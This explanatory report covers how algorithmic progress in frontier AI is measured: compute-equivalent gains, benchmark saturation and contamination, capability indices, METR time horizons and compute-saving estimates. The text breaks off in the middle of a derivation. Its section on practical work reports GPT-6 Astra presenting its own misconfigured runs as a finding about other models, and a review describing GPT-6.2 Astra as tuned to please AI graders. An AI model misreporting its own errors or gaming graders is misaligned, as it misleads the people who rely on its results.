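# How algorithmic progress in frontier AI is measured and how new methods become known

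## What algorithmic progress means and what has to be known to measure it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the amount of computation that developers need to train a system to a given level of ability. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have improved partly because their developers use far more computation for each new model, and partly because of algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more out of the computation they have. Most published estimates count better training data along with better algorithms in the strict sense. For that reason Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, thinks the name is probably a misnomer and prefers "software progress", though "algorithmic progress" remains the usual term.

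Researchers who study algorithmic progress try to measure its pace, meaning how much less computation a given ability requires this year than last, and to find out what the advances are. They can do one without the other. An outsider may establish that a company's new model needed a third of the usual computation without knowing why. Even a paper that describes a new method in full may not show how much computation it saves at the size of model that the leading companies train.

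### The basic terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs improve. *Training compute* is the count of arithmetic operations this takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the standard approximation

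C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or some four million times as much. Compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

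The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data; a language model does this by predicting text. *Post-training* then adapts it to particular tasks, using methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. "Reasoning" models use extra compute during inference to work through intermediate steps before answering. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It spreads abilities cheaply, but it cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher model.

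Measuring algorithmic progress also requires a measure of capability. The oldest one for language models is *loss*, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. It is the model's average prediction error on text that its developers held back from training, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

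A *benchmark* is a fixed set of scored tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems. Loss is a smoother measure than benchmark scores, but it doesn't compare models fairly when their training data differ, because a model gets a lower loss on text that resembles what it trained on. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses benchmark scores instead of loss for this reason. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale.

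### The curve and the compute-equivalent gain

Put training compute on the horizontal axis of a graph, in powers of ten, and capability on the vertical axis. For any one way of training, more compute gives more capability, and the points fall along a fairly regular curve. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Ho and colleagues start from one that gives the loss L as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

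E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the errors from finite model size and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow.

When someone finds a better method, the same capability takes less compute, so the whole curve moves to the left. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the change in two ways: as less compute for a fixed capability, or as more capability for a fixed amount of compute. The first is the usual definition of algorithmic progress. It has the advantage of a consistent unit, whereas equal gains in benchmark points can represent very different improvements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives the example of a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% and another from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are five points, but the first cuts errors by less than half and the second cuts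 them about 500-fold.

The size of the shift is the *compute-equivalent gain*. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C by the new method, and measure that.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second result.
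4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose the old method scores 60% on a benchmark after 10²⁴ FLOP of training and the new one scores 70% with the same compute. If the old method would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain, so the new model has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a company also doubles its training compute, its effective compute rises to 10²⁵ FLOP.

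That last step assumes that the gain is still 5 at the larger size, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that the gain from some innovations grows with compute, and therefore treats the gain as a function of compute. All these figures also depend on the *reference method*, the older way of training used for comparison. A model's effective compute is larger when measured against the methods of 2018 than against those of 2023, so a figure means very little without its reference method.

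Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to image recognition. They found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the neural network that had set the record in 2012. For 2012 to 2018, they multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this estimate speculative because it applies a result about image recognition to the largest experiments in AI generally.

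The definition limits Hernandez and Brown's figure to *catch-up progress*, the reduction in compute needed to repeat a result that someone had already achieved. The figure leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the progress left out was larger than the progress they measured. They guessed that an older game-playing method, if scaled up, might have needed 1,000 times the compute or more to play Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo.

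Distillation causes the other difficulty. Anson Ho points out that a developer that has never trained anything above 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reach its existing abilities with less compute, but cannot use it to exceed those abilities with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. "Effective compute" therefore overstates what the developer can achieve.

### From a halving time to a yearly factor

Some estimates come as a halving time, others as a factor per year. If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, then over twelve months it halves 12/h times, and the yearly factor is

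2^(12/h).

A halving time of 8 months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. For a yearly factor g, the halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of g.

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Saving after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 13× |
| 12 months | 2× | 32× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 180× |
| 6 months | 4× | 1,000× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 100,000× |

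The last column shows why the error bars matter. Ho and colleagues put the halving time for language-model pre-training at about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3, which compounds over five years to a saving of between 20-fold and 4,000-fold.

### Four causes of a better model

A new model can outperform the last one for four reasons, and people tend to call all of them "better algorithms" in casual conversation.

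A new *method* changes how the model learns, meaning its architecture, the rule that adjusts its parameters, or the reinforcement-learning procedure. The standard example is the switch around 2017 from LSTMs (networks that process text one token after another) to the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's leading models.

Better *data* can change what the model learns from without changing the training procedure. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Makers of newer datasets filter scrapes of the whole web with classifiers that predict which text will help. Companies also pay experts to write new material.

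*Engineering* gets more work out of the same hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of FlashAttention, a faster way of running the attention part of a transformer on a chip, which apparently made some training setups three times as fast. Measuring progress in FLOP misses this speedup almost entirely, because FLOP counts operations rather than the time or money they take.

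Then there is more *compute*, from more chips, newer chips or longer runs.

Engineering is the easiest of these to misclassify. Byrnes imagines a company that runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then work it back up to 60%. The company could call this recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic advance, but if the growth in compute was calculated with the new chips at 60%, it already includes the recovery, and multiplying the two would count it twice.

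Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the term "compute multiplier" in dollars. With a 2× multiplier, a score of 40% on a coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, counts running models more efficiently on the hardware among the sources of such gains, and says that new generations of hardware have the same effect. His 2× is therefore not the same quantity as a compute-equivalent gain of 2, which is measured in FLOP.

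Hernandez and Brown describe a case where compute and dollar cost fell at very different rates. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, another image-recognition network, fell tenfold in about four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips contributed to the drop in cost, but neither reduces the FLOP needed.

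The cause of a gain in capability therefore can't be determined from the gain alone. On the graph, a higher point may lie further right on the old curve, or it may lie on a new one. Usually both have happened. Amodei writes that companies use efficiency gains to train smarter models, not to train the old ones for less. Better methods and bigger budgets thus tend to arrive in the same release, which makes them hard to tell apart afterwards.

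Holding compute constant rules out one of the four. Gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020. Anson Ho notes that the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Capability can even rise while compute falls. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

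More compute cannot explain such cases, but it is still unclear how much of the improvement came from the method, the data, or a larger teacher model whose compute nobody counted. Separating these takes an experiment such as an *ablation*, in which researchers remove or revert one component, train again and measure how much performance drops.

### Compute, capability and date

Estimating the pace of algorithmic progress from existing models requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model, how capable it is, and when it appeared.

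Capability is the easiest to get. Companies advertise their benchmark scores, and outsiders can test a released model themselves.

The date is usually easy to establish, though release dates lag behind the work. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, in the first months of 2024. The model came out that June. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a dating error of four months changes the expected compute by a factor of 1.4. This matters little if every developer has the same lag, but more if one of them holds finished models back.

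Leading companies withhold their compute figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on their openness, found them least open about training data, training compute and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that companies no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic.

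An outsider can estimate the compute used to train a model in two ways. The first uses the formula 6ND, which multiplies the number of parameters (N) by the number of training tokens (D) and by six. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the run. Without the inputs for either method, an outsider's figure for a frontier model is an educated guess.

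Partial disclosure is of limited use for measuring algorithmic progress. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, published a figure of about $6 million for training its V3 model. Amodei took the figure at face value but noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. He said only that his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train.

Even a company that published everything would have to decide which computation to count as training compute. Estimates normally cover the run that produced the finished model and leave out the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only some $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. A fall in estimated training compute could therefore partly reflect work moving from the final run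 to experiments or to generating synthetic data, and hardly anyone outside the companies could tell. Figures for post-training compute are scarcer still, so the published estimates mostly describe pre-training.

Companies withhold their methods as well as figures such as compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced models, and accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify this. Outsiders can often put rough bounds on a missing compute figure, but they have no comparable way to estimate an unpublished method. They depend on what researchers publish, what departing staff take with them, and what they can infer from the finished model.

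## What benchmark gains do and do not show about new methods

Benchmark scores are usually the first evidence outsiders get about a new model. A sudden rise often leads people to suspect that the company has found a new method. Before concluding this, an analyst has to check that the rise is real, and then consider what else could have caused it.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a certain range of ability. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Timothy Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the leading models all score near its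 maximum, as they do on MMLU. A better method introduced after that point barely changes the scores.

*Contamination* means that test problems or their solutions have got into a model's training data. The model can then score well from memory.

SWE-bench Verified had both contaminated problems and faulty tests. It gives a model real bug reports from open-source software projects and checks the proposed fix by running tests. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collected the companies' own figures as of December 2025, which were 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws don't simply cancel out, even though contamination raises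 scores and faulty tests lower them. If a test rejects correct fixes, a model that remembers the accepted fix has an advantage over one that works out its own. A gain of a point or two could therefore come from a better method or just from better recall.

Newer benchmarks also saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the most difficult tests in 2025. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98% on it. Some benchmarks are also flawed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had reviewed eight benchmarks, of which it verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

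Test makers replace old tests and keep new ones secret, which can change the rankings. Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes a combined index of model ability, revised it twice in the week after GPT-6 Astra came out. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the firm dropped a saturated science test, added new tests and raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra 66 to 61 at the start of the week, and by the end they were tied at 53.

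### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Since single benchmarks last only a few years at best, anyone who wants a long trend has to join several together. The *Rosetta Stone* paper and Epoch AI's ECI both do this with item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The assumption is that

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

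C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has the shallower slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in capability therefore produces a score gain more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

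Results from models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose for simplicity that every slope is 0.1. An old model scores 50% on a medium benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A new model scores 73% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 10 points higher. If the new model also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, then the hard benchmark is 10 points more difficult than the medium one. Even without testing the old model on the hard benchmark, we can estimate that it should score about 27%.

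Real scores never agree this neatly, so a program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions fit the data as well as possible. *Rosetta Stone* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the ECI's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

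The ECI calculation uses no release dates or compute figures. This keeps assumptions about the pace of progress out of the index, but it also means a higher ECI alone isn't enough to identify the cause of the gain. Even extra compute during inference can raise the ECI, since Epoch AI often tests models at high reasoning settings.

In autumn 2026, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart report, Fable 5.1 was at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Such movements are normal, because each new batch of results changes the whole fit and can shift the score of a model that has not changed. The margins of error are also large compared with the gaps between leading models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress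 has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0).

A single score also hides specialisation. Jaeho Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. *Rosetta Stone* reported a similar pattern a year earlier. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

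Epoch AI treats the ECI scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI ability, disputes this. It compares the ECI to IQ, since the size of a point on both scales comes from a statistical model, and adds that the benchmarks depend partly on the AI models. This is a fair reason not to read much into a gentle bend in the curve, but it matters less for ranking two models whose scores are far apart.

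Anthropic's AECI is its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It uses the same statistical approach but combines internal benchmarks with public ones, according to the method notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. AECI scores therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's, and outsiders can't recalculate them.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead places tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take people. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, that take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. They time skilled people on these tasks, run each model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's *50% time horizon*.

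By this measure, Lee reports, GPT-2 could handle tasks of about two seconds, GPT-4 four minutes and GPT-5 three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 12 hours. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would make the estimate more precise, but at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000.

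Analysts can also require a higher success rate. At 80%, the horizon is much shorter. It was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

Time horizons and benchmark indices have moved together so far. The *Rosetta Stone* researchers fitted the relation

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is capability on the paper's original scale. GPT-5, at 2.65, comes out at 181 minutes, which is METR's three hours. On the ECI scale a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly five points when Epoch AI launched the index. Some analysts now use this relation to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure well. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated from the AECI that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the relation still holds beyond the range in which anyone has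 checked it.

### The jump of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful test case because it scored above Anthropic's own trend. A straight line through the company's earlier models rises about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which puts it roughly five months ahead of trend. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the model could handle tasks a little over twice as long as the trend predicted.

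If the same data are described as an acceleration, its size depends on where the analyst bends the trend line. Anthropic tried several places. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) with the bend at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) with the bend at Opus 4.6. The steeper figure is based on very few models over two months. The distance from the old line is a safer description, although it is also uncertain. The public ECI's intervals for leading models in late 2025 were six to eight points wide. If the AECI is about as precise, the true distance could be anywhere from two to nine points.

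Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview nine days later and scored close to the earlier trend line. Whatever raised Mythos Preview above that line therefore did not do the same for all of Anthropic's new models.

A larger training run would easily explain this jump if Anthropic's training compute grew faster than it had between its earlier models. Leaked material described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train it. That is roughly what the industry's long-run growth in training compute would predict for a leading model in 2026, and the trend line already includes ordinary compute growth. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the training compute of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, along with the curve that relates compute to AECI under the older method.

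Anthropic gave a different explanation. After interviewing the people involved, it called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", and withheld the details as sensitive. This is direct testimony from the only people who could know that a new method contributed, but it doesn't show how much of the 5.8 points came from the method. The result for Opus 4.7 doesn't refute this testimony, because Anthropic may have begun training that model before the method was ready, or the method may help only in larger models. An ablation at the full size of Mythos Preview would show how much the method contributed.

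AI-assisted research as an explanation concerns how quickly researchers find methods, so it can be true alongside a new method or a larger run. Testing it requires records of who did what, or a comparison of research speed with and without AI. Later evidence is mixed. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam (2026) notes that METR, after its own investigation, judged AI assistance the likely main cause of Anthropic's faster progress by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

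The choice of benchmarks could also have inflated the jump, because Anthropic may have optimised more for the skills its internal tests measure, such as coding. This is the easiest explanation to check. The company could recalculate the line with only public benchmarks, then leave out one benchmark at a time and see whether Mythos Preview stays above it. If removing one or two tests eliminated most of the distance, the jump could be explained without a general new method.

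### Benchmark scores and practical work

A gain that passes all those checks may still be smaller in practice than on tests. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks whose answers a program can grade. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 on its 16-point "messiness" scale. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

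Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded them as it would grade employees. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. Every one of the outputs would still have needed revision or been unusable. In one pilot experiment Astra set the token limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A further round in November included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

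Such results don't necessarily show a lack of progress, because a test that drops tasks once models master them will keep producing low scores. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from this test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index are low but rising quickly. The index has 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. Not all of the gain came from the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which puts the top score at 15.8%, says that the newer models also had stronger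 *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. AI judges, tried as a replacement for the human evaluators, rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times too highly. Automatic grading can therefore overstate practical ability even when the tasks are realistic.

Naam makes the broadest criticism, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from the ECI were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

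Part of the 33-fold gap was foreseeable. METR times generally skilled programmers, and it acknowledged that an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's programmers more than two hours, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained at OpenAI. METR also found fairly consistent results between its tidier and messier tasks, although none was very messy. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so practical ability could trail the benchmarks by a fixed delay and still grow just as fast. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening therefore matters more than the gap's size, but that evidence covers only a few months at one company.

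Users also disagree. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from November 2026, finds mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra despite its high scores, and describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will like. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, is much more impressed with Anthropic's model. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control an undocumented USB keyboard and wrote six playable games for it. He still thinks it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

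Benchmark gains are most likely to mislead when a method uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, because it trains models on the same kind of problem that benchmarks contain. Such a method may bring a large gain on tests and a much smaller one on work that can't be graded automatically. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from benchmarks would then apply only to the tests.

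### What a change of slope can support

The clearest change so far in the rate of benchmark progress came in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, from October 2024. Both changes came around when companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, so a new method is a natural explanation.

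A rough calculation shows how much that explanation would have to carry. Suppose that capability rises by k points each time effective compute doubles. If training compute doubles a times a year and algorithmic progress adds b doublings, the yearly slope is

k(a + b).

Fivefold yearly growth in training compute is about 2.3 doublings a year. Algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed for a given capability every eight months adds 1.5, for a total of 3.8 doublings of effective compute a year. If each doubling still improved capability by the same amount, a 90% steeper slope would require about 7.2 doublings a year. With no change in the growth of training compute, algorithmic progress would have to supply 4.9 of them, so the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 30-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold.

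That would be an extraordinary change, and is probably an overstatement. The formula leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use at inference. Reinforcement learning may also have raised k by improving scores on mathematics and coding tests more than the same amount of pre-training would. A new method was very likely involved, but the 90% does not measure how much compute it saved.

An analyst can be fairly confident that a change in a trend's slope is real if it appears at several companies and on measures built from different tests, and if it remains when any one benchmark is removed. The date of the change then narrows the search for its cause to methods that companies adopted at about that time. A single model above the trend line, such as Mythos Preview, supports only a claim about that model. In both cases, the analyst can convert the gain into a compute saving only with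 estimates of how much compute went into the models before and after it.

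## Estimating compute savings from published models

Most estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress come from models that developers have already released. Researchers gather the training compute, release date and capability of as many models as they can, and work out how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. This costs far less than training new models for an experiment. But developers improved their methods and raised their compute at the same time, so researchers have to separate the two effects.

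To estimate compute savings from published models, researchers can take models of similar capability and draw a line through the ones that used the least compute, or they can fit an equation to all the models at once. Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls the first method "lines on a graph" and the second "fancy statistics".

### Record-low compute at a fixed capability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the line-drawing procedure in an appendix:

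1. Choose a narrow band of capability. The paper uses bands 0.3 points wide on its combined benchmark scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A single exact level would contain hardly any models.
2. Find the earliest model in the band with a known training compute.
3. Go forward in time and keep each model in the band that used less compute than every model before it.
4. If at least three such models exist, plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.

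If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the yearly saving is 10^s. For just two models, the yearly factor is

R^(12/m),

where R is the ratio of their training compute and m is the number of months between them.

Suppose one model reaches the band with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches it 15 months later with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The saving is fivefold over 15 months, or 5^(12/15) ≈ 3.6-fold a year. If the second model had come out one month after the first, the same fivefold saving would imply 5^12, or about 244 million-fold a year.

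*Rosetta Stone* reports an example of this in its own data. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to about 244 million times in a year, which is clearly not how fast training efficiency was improving. The two companies had developed their models in parallel with different methods, so the month between the releases does not measure how long it took to find a better method.

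Short gaps also magnify errors in the compute estimates. If the true ratio in the example could be anything from 2.5 to 10, the 15-month gap gives a yearly factor between 2.1 and 6.3, while the one-month gap gives one between 60,000 and a trillion.

Across ten bands, the *Rosetta Stone* procedure gave yearly compute savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The estimate was 300-fold for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 and 10-fold for the band from 1.4 to 1.7, although the two bands share two thirds of their range. A result that changes this much when the band moves slightly depends on a handful of models. The researchers used it only as a rough check on their main estimate.

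Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the simple approach deserves more weight. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from Artificial Analysis's index for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Instead of grouping models into score bands, Scher counted every model that scored at or above a given threshold. The median saving across thresholds was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted most was 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.

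The thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The most extreme one starts with xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later in the same range, apparently with far less compute. One critic objected that such cases drive the whole result, because developers like xAI had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher then left out Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The objection therefore explains only part of the high figure, but it does show why the median is the better summary.

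Errors in the compute figures are a more general weakness of this method. If a database underestimates a model's compute, that model can set a false record and pull the line down, but an overestimate usually has no effect because the model doesn't set a record. An early version of Scher's analysis produced an estimate of about 200-fold a year, largely because the entries for two models were wrong.

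As a check, Scher compared two models from one developer, Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is a 40-fold reduction per year, and differences between companies can't explain it. However, some of the compute saved in training has moved to inference, because the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It produces so many more tokens that it costs more to run.

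Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure the rise in capability. *Rosetta Stone* found that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year among models with similar training compute, with a median of about 0.4. Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which used similar compute five years later. He uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's non-reasoning models to convert the improvement into a compute saving of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Because the models are five years apart, an error of a few months in their dates would barely change the estimate.

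### Fitting an equation to all the models

The alternative is to fit an equation to data from every model, whatever its capability. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this removes the need to choose a capability threshold and in effect averages over all thresholds. However, it requires a lot of data, and the researcher has to assume a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

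Ho and colleagues applied this approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by loss on standard collections of text, mainly from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Their equation is the ordinary scaling law with two growth terms added:

L = E + A/(N·e^(α′t))^α + B/(D·e^(β′t))^β

- L, N and D are the loss, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, as before.
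- E, the irreducible part of the loss, is zero in the preferred version, because the data were too poor to estimate it.
- A and B set the size of the errors from finite model size and finite data, and differ between the test texts.
- α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.
- t is the number of years since a chosen reference year.
- α′ and β′ are the rates of algorithmic progress. They describe how fast each parameter and each token becomes more productive.

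At t = 0 the two growth terms equal 1, which leaves the ordinary scaling law. A year later, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens performs as if it had N·e^α′ parameters and D·e^β′ tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(α′ + β′) a year.

Suppose better methods double the effective amount of data every 12 months and the effective number of parameters every 24 months. After 24 months, effective data has grown fourfold and effective parameters twofold, so effective compute has grown eightfold. That is three doublings in 24 months, or one every eight months.

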